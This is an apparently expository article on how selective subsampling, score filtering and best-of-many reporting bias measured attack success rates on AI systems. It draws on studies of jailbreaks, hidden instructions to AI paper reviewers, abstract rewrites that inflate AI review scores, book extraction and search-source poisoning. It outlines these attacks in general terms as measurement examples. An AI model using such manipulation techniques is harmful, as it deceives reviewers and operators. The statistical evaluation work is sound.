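# Selection bias in measuring attacks on AI systems from a subsample of outputs

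## Attack success rates and how a selective subsample changes them

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it behave in a way that its developer or operator wants to prevent. Researchers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of the attacker's goals, that count as successes. Companies and researchers use this rate to compare models, rank attacks and decide whether a safeguard works.

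Researchers often compute an attack success rate from only some of the outputs. They may have tested only items above a certain score, checked by hand only the outputs that caught their attention, or received only what a provider chose to release. If successes were more or less likely than failures to be included, the subsample's rate will differ from the rate across all outputs, sometimes by a large factor.

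### Three kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three openly downloadable models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One method translated the requests into languages in which little text exists. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. When a second language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing, the same method succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%).

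Attackers can also target the AI tools that some conferences and journals use to help review papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with concealed instructions to an AI reviewer, often in white or microscopic type. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rewrite the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, leaving the rest of each paper unchanged. They compared eight AI reviews from before the change with eight from after it. With the best of three rewriting strategies, the average rating rose for more than 60% of the papers and rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38%.

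Extraction attacks try to make a model reproduce text from its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments yielded 10% or less.

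The first study counts requests and judges success with a word list or a grading model. The second counts papers and judges success by comparing ratings statistically. The third counts books and judges success by searching for long matching passages. A percentage from any of them means little unless the reader knows what the study counted and out of what total.

### What a success rate estimates

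In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) provide a framework for stating this precisely, based on inferential statistics and social science measurement theory. They argue that an attack success rate estimates some quantity in a population, and that nobody can tell whether the estimate is good before stating which quantity it is. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. A plainer name is the target rate, meaning the true success rate in the whole population that a claim is about.

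In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, four choices determine the target rate. The researcher must choose a criterion of success, in effect the verdict an ideal expert would give on every output, and a distribution of goals, such as all the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed chatbot. The researcher must also specify the conditions of the attack, such as how much access the attacker has to the model, and an aggregation rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. The aggregation rule matters because, as they point out, most published attack success rates give the share of goals the attacker met rather than the share of attacks that worked, which makes the name misleading.

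In an actual experiment, researchers replace these ideals with things they can obtain. In place of the criterion of success, they use a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts. The judge can be wrong, as the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% suggests. In place of the distribution of goals, they use a sampling frame, which is the list of prompts or papers from which they draw the items to test. This list can fit the population badly. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues went through ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had classed as forbidden political requests under OpenAI's usage policy. Only one was a prompt whose answer would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on that list is therefore weak evidence of how often the model breaks the policy.

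An attack success rate can also be wrong because of what happens after the attack has run, when someone computes the rate on only some of the outputs, called the subsample. Each output has an inclusion probability, which is the chance that it enters the subsample. Good prompts and a perfect judge don't prevent this error, because it comes from which verdicts are included in the calculation.

That error undermines inferential and evaluative claims, but not descriptive ones. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 65%, compared with 40% for an older one. Saying that 65 exceeds 40 is a descriptive claim about the outputs the team judged, and it is true whatever the team left out. Saying that the new method succeeds more often in general is an inferential claim about a population beyond those outputs. Saying that the new method is better is an evaluative claim, which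 also requires the quantity measured in that population to be a sensible measure of "better". Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial, where the survival rate among participants is a fact and the survival rate among future patients is an inference.

### The selection ratio

A short derivation shows how large the damage is. Let *a* be the target rate, and let *q* be the inclusion probability of a failed output. Suppose successes are *r* times as likely as failures to enter the subsample, so that their inclusion probability is *rq*. The number *r* is the selection ratio. Out of *N* outputs, the subsample will on average contain *N* × *a* × *rq* successes and *N* × (1 − *a*) × *q* failures. Divide the successes by the total, and both *N* and *q* cancel:

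observed rate = *ra* / (*ra* + 1 − *a*)

The result is simpler in odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds of success are *a*/(1 − *a*) in the population and *r* times that in the subsample.

In a hypothetical example, an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are successes, so the target rate is 10%. The provider releases 1,000 outputs, including 250 successes. It has released a quarter of the successes but only one in twelve of the failures (750 of 9,000), so the selection ratio is 3. The odds of success rise from 1 to 9 in the full set to 1 to 3 in the released sample, which has a success rate of 25%.

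An analyst who takes the release for a random sample will put the usual 95% interval around this figure. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 22.3% to 27.7%. It misses the true rate, which is more than 12 points below its lower end, because the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random draw and not for a draw that favoured successes.

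How much a given ratio changes the rate depends on the starting rate. The following values are calculated from the formula using invented target rates and ratios.

| Target rate | Observed, r = 1/3 | Observed, r = 3 | Observed, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% |

When successes are rare, selection makes the measured rate nearly *r* times the target rate, which is a problem for measuring uncommon failures of a well-defended system. When almost every attack succeeds, a ratio above 1 can raise the measured rate only slightly, but a ratio below 1, such as a provider creates by holding back its worst outputs, can lower it considerably. A ratio of 3 adds the most percentage points, 27, when the target rate is about 37%.

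The effects of successive selections multiply, though each step may look modest by itself. If a journalist picks outputs from the invented release and is twice as likely to pick a success as a failure, the overall ratio is 3 × 2 = 6 and the success rate among her picks will be about 40%.

Selection can also distort comparisons between attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attack truly succeeds 10% of the time and another 20%. If the first reaches the analyst through a selection with a ratio of 3 and the second through a random sample, the analyst sees success rates of 25% and 20% and wrongly ranks the first attack higher. If both attacks pass through a selection with the same ratio, their ranking and the ratio between their odds of success stay the same, but the difference in percentage points generally changes.

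Anyone who knows *r* can invert the formula to get the target rate, *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the observed rate. An observed rate of 25% corresponds to a target rate of 14% if *r* is 2, 10% if *r* is 3 and 6% if *r* is 5. But the release does not include *r*, and calculating it requires knowing how many successes and how many failures were left out.

### Meng's identity and the size of the sample

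Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why collecting more data can fail to fix selection bias, using the polls before the 2016 US presidential election as his main case. He assigns two numbers to every member of the population. For attacks, *G* is 1 if the output is a success and 0 if it is not, and *R* is 1 if the output is in the subsample and 0 otherwise. The observed success rate is the average of *R* × *G* over all outputs, divided by the average of *R*, which equals the fraction sampled, *f*.

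Subtracting the target rate, the average of *G*, leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). The result is Meng's identity:

observed rate − target rate = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across all outputs, between being included in the subsample and being a success, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals √(*a*(1 − *a*)) for a yes-or-no outcome. Meng describes the three factors as data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any subsample, however it came about.

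In the invented example, *f* is 0.1, so the middle term is √9 = 3, and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The error is 0.15, so the correlation is 0.15 / (3 × 0.3), or about 0.17. Many researchers would call that correlation weak, but it makes the reported rate two and a half times the true rate.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would give an estimate with the same mean squared error. It is approximately *f* / ((1 − *f*)ρ²), which is 4 in the example. The 1,000 outputs that the provider released therefore give an estimate only as accurate as four outputs drawn at random would.

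If the provider releases 4,000 outputs under the same policy, with *r* still at 3, the release contains all 1,000 successes and 3,000 failures. The observed rate is still 25%, because *q*, which determines how many outputs are released, cancelled in the derivation of the selection ratio. The 95% interval has narrowed from 2.7 points either way to 1.3, so the analyst is more confident in the same wrong number. Beyond 4,000 outputs, the provider has only failures left to add, and the rate begins to fall. It is still 14% at 7,000 outputs and reaches 10% when all the outputs are released.

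A larger population makes the false confidence worse. Meng shows that the error, measured in the standard errors of a simple random sample, equals ρ × √(*N* − 1). For the 10,000 invented outputs, that is about 17 standard errors. If the population and the release both grow tenfold and the correlation stays the same, the error is still 15 points but equals 53 standard errors. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For 2016, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support to a large online survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, carry only as much information about the vote share as a random sample of about 400.

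Later surveys show the same pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a large poll taken before the 2024 US election. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote tended to fall outside the usual interval as the state samples grew, and the error exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The effect was milder for Kamala Harris. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of vaccination in India with an official benchmark. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

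Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested selective sampling on AI outputs in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used a public set of conversations in which people had rated every chatbot response from 1 to 100 and chosen the response they preferred. Because every response had a rating, the true averages were known. They then drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, against 54.1 for the rest, so the samples overrepresented low ratings. When 5% of the responses were sampled, the correlation between inclusion and rating had a magnitude of only about 0.03. The bias nevertheless persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time. The test measured average ratings rather than attack success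 rates, but Meng's identity applies to both.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an article that had used the correlation to fault large surveys, criticizes it as a measure of data quality because it can rise without any change in how people enter the sample. In the invented example, ρ climbs from 0.17 to 0.41 as the release grows from 1,000 to 4,000 outputs, even though the selection ratio stays at 3 and the error stays at 15 points. The selection ratio therefore describes a release policy better, and the correlation is more useful for working out how much the policy reduces the effective sample size. The reply also objects that the framework leaves out every error other than sampling bias. Meng accepts this when he requires that the recorded values be trustworthy. A judge who miscounts successes adds another error to the one in the identity.

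Neither ρ nor *r* can be estimated from the subsample alone, because every output in it has *R* = 1 and a correlation with *R* can't be calculated when *R* doesn't vary. An analyst also needs some knowledge of how outputs entered the subsample.

### Three kinds of selection

Statisticians would call the outcomes of outputs outside the subsample missing data, because they exist but the analyst does not see them. The standard classification of missing data goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, give precise definitions. Data are missing completely at random if the probability of the pattern of gaps does not depend on the data at all. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if that probability may depend on values the analyst can see but, given those, does not depend on the values the analyst cannot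 see. Otherwise, they are missing not at random. Seaman and colleagues found that writers had used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin required the condition to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later writers required it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The second sense suits a sampling rule better, since a rule covers all the samples it might produce.

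This gives three situations for attack success rates. In the first, selection is unrelated to success. If the provider in the invented example had picked its 1,000 outputs at random, about 100 would have been successes, and an ordinary confidence interval of about 2 percentage points either way would have contained the true 10% rate in roughly 95 of 100 such samples.

In the second case, selection is related to success only through categories that the analyst knows, while in the third it depends on success itself, even within a category. Both can produce the same overall success rate. The table below, also with invented numbers, divides the 10,000 outputs into two genres and shows two possible releases, each with 250 successes among 1,000 outputs.

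| Genre | All outputs (successes) | Release A (successes) | Release B (successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 2,000 (800) | 600 (240) | 300 (200) |
| Other text | 8,000 (200) | 400 (10) | 700 (50) |
| Total | 10,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (250) | 1,000 (250) |

Release A contains far too much fiction, the genre in which the attack works best, but within each genre the provider chose outputs at random. The success rates by genre, 40% for fiction and 2.5% for other text, are therefore right. An analyst who knows that fiction makes up a fifth of all outputs can use them to calculate the overall success rate, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

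In Release B, the provider was three times as likely to include a success as a failure within each genre. Applying the same weighting to the observed genre rates of 67% and 7% gives an overall rate of 19%, which is closer to the true rate than 25% but still almost twice as high. The analyst could not detect this error from Release B alone, because a population with true genre rates of 67% and 7%, sampled at random within each genre, could have produced the same 1,000 outputs.

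*Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021), summarising Rubin's scheme, states that whether data are missing at random "cannot be determined empirically." Kawano and colleagues likewise conclude that, in AI evaluation, the labels alone cannot confirm either the selection process or a correction for it. They therefore recommend probability samples, in which the evaluator knows every item's probability of inclusion and none is zero. They add that much human grading of deployed systems does not meet this standard, because graders often read conversations selected because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention.

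The kind of selection also depends on what data the analyst has. In the experiment by Kawano and colleagues, the chance of entering the sample depended only on whether the user had chosen the response. An analyst who has that information for every response faces the second situation and can correct the average, while an analyst who has the same sample without that information faces the third. A provider that publishes how it picked its outputs, along with the totals in each category, can therefore make the correction possible without releasing any more outputs.

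Many statistical tools for AI evaluation assume the first situation. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that existing methods for combining a few human ratings with many ratings from a language model assume the human ratings are missing completely at random, but that in practice whether a rating is completed can depend on the rater or the content. If an attack aims to produce disturbing outputs and raters skip such outputs, for instance, the third situation is a more natural starting assumption.

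### Bias and an openly declared change of target

Whether a rate from a subsample is biased depends on the claim it is used to support. The rate is unbiased if, apart from chance, it matches the rate for the whole population that the claim describes. In the invented example, the 25% figure is unbiased for the claim "25% of the released outputs are successes", which is the right claim for someone who wants to know what a reader of the release will come across. The same figure is biased for the claim "The attack succeeds 25% of the time".

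Authors can correctly report a success rate for a selected subsample if they say what it covers. Li and colleagues report that their success rate rises from about 38% to more than 50% among papers that the AI reviewer had at first advised rejecting. Both figures can be right, but a reader would be wrong to quote the higher one for papers in general. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims further. They mainly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, and they call their findings a descriptive statement about particular experiments, with no general claim about how much of a book one can extract from such models.

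Two attack success rates are not directly comparable if they measure different quantities under the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the experimenters had generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they had judged a single response. Each figure may estimate its own target rate accurately, but the two targets differ, much as two-year survival differs from three-year survival. The comparison therefore lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and testing more requests would not fix this.

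Precise wording fixes an undeclared change of target, provided that somebody cares about the narrower population, but correcting bias requires information about the outputs that were left out. An author cannot avoid bias by declaring afterwards that the target was "the outputs we found worth reporting". If people had to see whether the attack succeeded before deciding which outputs belonged to the population, their decision partly determined the success rate.

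## Testing only items with a certain starting score

Many evaluations first run the system without the attack, then keep only the items that received certain scores. Studies of image attacks keep the pictures the model classified correctly, studies of detector evasion keep the texts the detector flagged, and studies of AI reviewers keep the papers the reviewer rejected. This selection happens before the attack, but it can still make the selection ratio differ from 1, because items with different starting scores are rarely equally easy to attack.

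Filtering by starting score makes sense because an attack cannot flip a paper to acceptance if the reviewer already accepts it. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks that alter only the audio given to models that process sound, images and text, leaves out questions that the model answered wrongly before the attack. Including them would count the model's ordinary errors as successful attacks and inflate the success rate.

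### How the filter changes the denominator

A filtered rate describes a smaller population. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, reports both a filtered and an unfiltered measure. Its attack success rate is the share of initially correct items that the attack turns into errors. Its adversarial accuracy is the share of all items that the model still gets right when under attack. The two are linked:

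accuracy under attack = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A answers 90% of items correctly and an attack makes half of those answers wrong, while model B answers 60% correctly and the attack makes 60% of those wrong. Measured on initially correct items, the attack success rate is higher for model B, at 60% against 50%. But as a share of all items, the attack causes more new errors for model A, at 45% against 36%.

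The two models will also usually be tested on different items. *MissClick* (2026), which tests attacks on models that click on parts of a screen, starts from 1,272 tasks. For attacks that aim to redirect the click to a chosen element, it keeps only the tasks that contain a suitable element and that the model had completed correctly. This leaves 769 tasks for one model and 801 for the other. All of these attacks on a given model use the same tasks, so comparisons between them are sound, but a comparison between the models reflects both their robustness and the difference in tasks.

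*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) gives enough counts to calculate the rate among flagged answers and among all answers. The researchers had a language model rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in the style of named authors and scored each version with a commercial detector of AI text. Before rewriting, 699 answers were flagged, meaning they scored at least 50%. Afterwards, 632 of those scored below 50%, which is 90% of the flagged answers and 64% of all answers. Another 15 answers rose from below 50% to at least 50%, and an evaluation restricted to answers flagged before rewriting would omit them.

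Under a stricter threshold, the study reports that 71% of answers finished with a score below 10%, both among all answers and among only those that started at 50% or above. The two figures match by coincidence. The count for all answers includes 214 that started below 50%, most of them below 20%, so rewriting had little room to lower their scores.

### Regression to the mean

Filtering on a starting score causes a further problem when the score varies by chance. Suppose an AI reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting any of 1,000 papers each time it runs. The first run accepts about 200 and rejects about 800. A researcher keeps only the rejected papers and runs the reviewer on them again without changing a word. It now accepts about 160, which looks like a 20% attack success rate even though there was no attack. If the researcher had also rerun the 200 accepted papers, about 160 of them would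 have been rejected. The overall acceptance rate would have stayed at about 20%, but the filter leaves out the changes from acceptance to rejection.

Items chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on the next run, an effect called regression to the mean. A score reflects both lasting features of an item and luck. Choosing items with low scores also selects for bad luck, which does not carry over.

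*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows the effect in real data from a benchmark that compares AI performance with and without added "skills". Its analysis covers 1,202 cells of results, each with at least two trials per condition. Among cells with a success rate of at least 80% without the skill, adding it appeared to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. In trials held out from the selection, the change in the same cells was only −0.5 points (95% interval −4.0 to +3.1). Cells picked because they showed a loss fell by an average of 56.2 points in the trials used to pick them and 9.9 points in the held-out trials, so part of that loss was real. The check needed no new data because it used some of the existing trials to select cells and others to measure the effect.

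Noisy selection can distort a whole dataset. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-examined ImageNet-v2, a newer version of a well-known image collection. Models were 11.7 points less accurate on it than on the original. Its creators had matched the new images to the old ones by how often human annotators agreed with the label, using about ten annotators per image. The pool of new images had lower agreement, so a new image with a high score was more likely to have scored high by chance than an original image with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare the mistake to flipping many fair coins ten times each and concluding that those that always land heads are two-headed. When they asked 40 annotators about each image, agreement averaged 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the original. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6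 points of the accuracy drop remained unexplained.

### Placebo runs and repeated baselines

A placebo run repeats the test on the same filtered items without the attack, to show how often the outcome changes by chance. Suppose an attack raises the chance of acceptance in the invented example from 20% to 35%. Of the 800 papers rejected at first, 280 are accepted with the attack, but 160 are accepted in the placebo run. Subtracting the placebo rate from the attack success rate leaves an effect of 15 percentage points.

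Finding the placebo rate requires a placebo run, because the overall acceptance rate does not determine it. Suppose instead that 800 of the papers have a 5% chance of acceptance and 200 have an 80% chance. The first run still accepts about 200 papers, but a second run accepts only about 70 of the 800 rejected papers, or 9%.

Averaging several baseline runs sorts the items better and makes each verdict steadier. If the researcher keeps only papers that the reviewer rejected three times in a row, almost all papers with an 80% chance of acceptance drop out, and the placebo rate falls to about 5%. A paper with a 20% chance of acceptance per run will win a majority of nine runs only about 2% of the time. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), on updates to commercial language models, cites a study in which testing each item once wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged items and missed 42% of those that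 had reliably changed. Its own tests use 50 runs per item.

Human peer review has also been tested by having the same papers judged twice without changes. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising papers, cites a 2021 experiment in which two independent committees disagreed on 23% of the papers they both judged. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, the second accepted roughly 15% of those the first had rejected. *APRES* applies the same check to AI reviewers by running each model twice on the same papers.

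When a system always gives the same output for the same input, repeating the input can't serve as a control, but making a neutral change to it can. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept the 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly, 38% of the original set. They applied ordinary distortions, such as random noise and changes in contrast, within the size limit they had set for attacks. For about half of the images, at least one model changed its classification. Attacks built from these fragile images also fooled other models far more often than attacks built from the rest. Images that every model classifies correctly at first can therefore still be easy to misclassify.

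The detector study by Ameen and colleagues lacks such a control. They scored each text once and did not test a generic rewrite, so they cannot separate the effect of imitating a named author from the effect of rewriting the text at all.

### Rephrased abstracts and AI reviewers

Li and colleagues tested their rewritten abstracts on 100 papers. Forty were human-written papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 40 were AI-generated papers rejected by Agents4Science, a conference for such work. The other 20 were published or forthcoming in *Nature Communications*. The main results cover only the 80 rejected papers, because their authors have the strongest incentive to manipulate a review.

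The 38% success rate is for the best of three rewriting strategies. It counts a paper only if the average of its eight ratings rose and a one-sided rank-sum test, which compares the order of the ratings before and after rewriting, gave a *p*-value below 0.05. The figure of over 60% requires only that the average rose. Among successful attacks, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

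The 60% figure is weak evidence on its own. Even if rewriting had no effect, the best of three new averages would beat the old one in up to three-quarters of cases, because choosing the best result after the attack favours lucky ones. The 38% figure is much stronger evidence. A test at the 5% level wrongly counts about 5% of ineffective attacks as successes, so trying three strategies would produce a false success in at most about 15% of cases.

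Regression to the mean does not explain the 38% either. Li and colleagues chose the papers using the conferences' decisions and earlier review scores, then collected new ratings for the experiment, so bad luck in the earlier scores could not carry over into the new baseline.

The paper offers further evidence that the improvement is not due to chance. Ratings became more consistent across the eight reviews, and scores for soundness and contribution rose along with the overall rating. But these measures cover only successful attacks and come from the same reviews as the overall rating, so a lucky set of reviews could raise them too. The transfer tests are more persuasive because abstracts optimised for one model or review prompt also raised ratings from other models or prompts, less often but by a similar amount when they succeeded.

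The success rate depended on the starting score. It was over 50% for papers that the AI reviewer first rejected, which had an average rating below 4, and below 30% for borderline papers, with ratings from 4 up to 7. The analysis pools both reviewer models, and the reported group sizes imply about 59 cases in the first group and 97 in the second. The higher rate therefore applies to a little over a third of the cases. Rates of 50% and 30% in groups of those sizes would average about 38%.

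This split could reintroduce regression to the mean if the same ratings were used both to sort the papers and as their baseline. Li and colleagues report no placebo run on unchanged abstracts, but averaging eight ratings should keep the effect small. The eight ratings they give as an example have a standard deviation of 0.64, so their average has a standard error of 0.23. If the papers' true averages had a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented value), a paper selected on one rating would move back toward the mean by about 29% of its distance from it. With eight ratings, that falls to about 5%, or a tenth of a point for a paper that starts two points below the mean. By comparison, successful attacks in the rejected group raised the average by at least 1.25 points.

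The attack worked less well on the *Nature Communications* papers, where Li and colleagues tried only the strongest strategy. It succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT 5.4 Mini. The 5% is one paper out of 20, which is the number of false positives expected by chance from the significance test.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, found a similar dependence on the starting score. They made six kinds of change to the abstracts of 300 conference papers and tested seven AI reviewers. In most cases, more ratings fell than rose. But when they split the papers at each reviewer's average rating, ratings tended to rise in the lower group and fall in the upper. For one reviewer, OpenReviewer, more complex wording produced a net change (the share of papers whose ratings rose minus the share whose ratings fell)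 of −5 percentage points overall, but +26 points in the lower group and −23 in the upper.

Chen and colleagues switched off random sampling in the reviewers, which they say eliminates regression to the mean from repeated random measurements. An unchanged abstract should indeed get the same rating again. But a rating can also depend on accidents of wording, and any rewrite replaces those accidents with new ones. Papers with unlucky wording would then tend to rise and those with lucky wording to fall, even if the rewriting had no persuasive force. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that floor and ceiling effects could contribute, because a rating near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall. The appropriate control would be a neutral paraphrase. Their results do show that the reviewers are sensitive to wording, which an author could exploit by keeping a version that happens to score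 well.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports the same pattern in comparisons between language models. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell on questions where it started high. Regression to the mean did not account for every change. One model family got worse in physics and better in law, while another did the reverse, and regression alone would not produce these differences between subjects.

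### The quality gate in Counter-GEO-Bench

Researchers can also filter items by the quality of the attack material. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tests defences against web pages written to slip false claims into AI search tools' answers. The researchers began with 1,000 search queries, each with five web sources. For each query, a language model wrote two new versions of one source, one that kept the facts and one that added a false claim.

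Each rewrite then received a quality score, the geometric mean of its scores for similarity to the original, length, predictability and naturalness. A query stayed in only if both its rewrites scored at least 0.65. The factual rewrite passed for 597 queries, the false one for 269, and both for 250. A human check of the materials removed three of these, leaving 247.

The gate is meant to represent an attacker who discards poor rewrites, but it also changed the mix of topics. It kept about 43% of the arts, literature and religion queries and about 16% of the software queries. As a result, the arts category rose from 3.5% of queries to 6.1%, while software fell from 10.7% to 6.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute such shifts to how natural the rewrites sounded in some categories, and to technical density or frequent refusals by the rewriting model in others.

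These two shifts alone would add only about 2 points to the overall attack success rate, even if the rate were 30 points above average for arts and 30 points below average for software. Reweighting the topics to their original shares would remove that error, but not any error from differences within a topic between the queries that passed and the three-quarters that failed.

Zheng and colleagues checked the gate's effect by having a different model rewrite the sources for the 247 queries. The attack success rate, which counts a partial success as half, was 55.7% for all the new rewrites and 59.3% for the 54 that met the 0.65 threshold. With only 54 queries, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The check also provides no information about the 753 excluded queries, because all 247 had already passed the gate with the first model's rewrites.

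An attacker could still have targeted many of the excluded queries. To build training data for a defence, Zheng and colleagues generated new false rewrites for the queries that had failed, using the reason for failure as guidance. Of the 750 queries that the gate had excluded, 326 eventually had a false rewrite that passed. The benchmark's success rate is therefore a better estimate for an attacker who gives up after one try than for one who revises.

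*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a similar filter and states that every result applies only to the items that passed it. It also reports how relaxing the filter changes the results.

### Sampling across the whole range of scores

Researchers can use starting scores to sample across the whole range of scores instead of excluding items beyond a cutoff. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this to test an automated system that scores students' written answers about workplace and study dilemmas. They had 26,571 responses to 30 test items. For each item, they divided the scale from 1 to 5 into ten equal bands of predicted score and randomly drew up to two responses from each band. Some bands were empty for some items, so the sample contained 545 responses instead of the maximum 600.

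Each combination of item and band is a stratum, one of the non-overlapping groups into which a population is divided before sampling. The design ensures that rare scores appear in the sample. It can show whether a manipulation works at all and, with enough responses per band, whether it works better on weak or strong answers. For example, Walsh and Ivan found that pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, while adding a stock phrase about being respectful raised it to 3.28.

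Without weights, these averages describe a population in which every band is about equally common. They do not estimate the average effect on the 26,571 responses, and 3.11 does not estimate the students' average score. Estimating either requires weighting each response by the number of responses it represents in the population. If a stratum contains 200 responses and the sample includes two of them, each has a weight of 100. The average weight in this study is about 49, but responses from crowded bands should have much larger weights than those from sparse ones.

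In a hypothetical population of 1,000 low-scoring, 8,000 middle-scoring and 1,000 high-scoring responses, a researcher samples 100 from each group. An attack succeeds on 40 of the low-scoring samples, 10 of the middle-scoring and 4 of the high-scoring. The unweighted attack success rate is 54 out of 300, or 18%. Weighting each sample by the number of responses it represents (10, 80 and 10 for the three groups) gives an estimated 1,240 successes among 10,000 responses, or 12.4%.

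Walsh and Ivan also measured change from the same scores they used to select the responses. If the system's scores vary from run to run, responses from the top bands will tend to score lower when rescored, and those from the bottom bands higher. Because the sample covers the whole scale, these movements should largely cancel in the overall average, which they could not do in a sample of rejects. Two manipulations that were close to placebos, naming the skill being tested and restating the scenario, changed the average by only 0.02 and 0.01 points. Estimates for a single band don't benefit from this cancellation and would need a fresh baseline score.

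## Reporting only the highest-scoring attacks, outputs or datasets

Researchers can also select results after an attack has run. They may judge only the most promising of many responses to a prompt, publish only the best of many attack variants, or average only over the datasets on which attacks worked best. These choices depend on the outcome, so weighting the results by genre or starting score cannot correct for them.

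### The best of many responses

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second. Suppose each response to a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of *K* responses fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

best-of-*K* success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

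The following values, calculated from the formula, show how fast this rate grows.

| Success rate per response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The last column applies to the 89% and 31% success rates compared earlier, both measured on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the first method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model rated every response from −1 to 1, and only the top-rated one went to the judge. The second method revised each prompt over 500 steps, and its single judged response came from the final prompt.

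The scoring model closely resembled the judge because the developers had trained both in the same way on different data from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment and let the judge itself pick the response, the success rate was only modestly higher. In effect, the first method was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded. For a request with a 1% success rate per response, this raises the odds of success from 1:99 to about 50:1, a selection ratio of roughly 5,000. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of the prompt versions the second method produced along the way, to give it as many chances.

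Best-of-many rates also depend on how success is spread across prompts. Suppose 20% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is then 20% whether we score one response per prompt or the best of 49. If every prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%.

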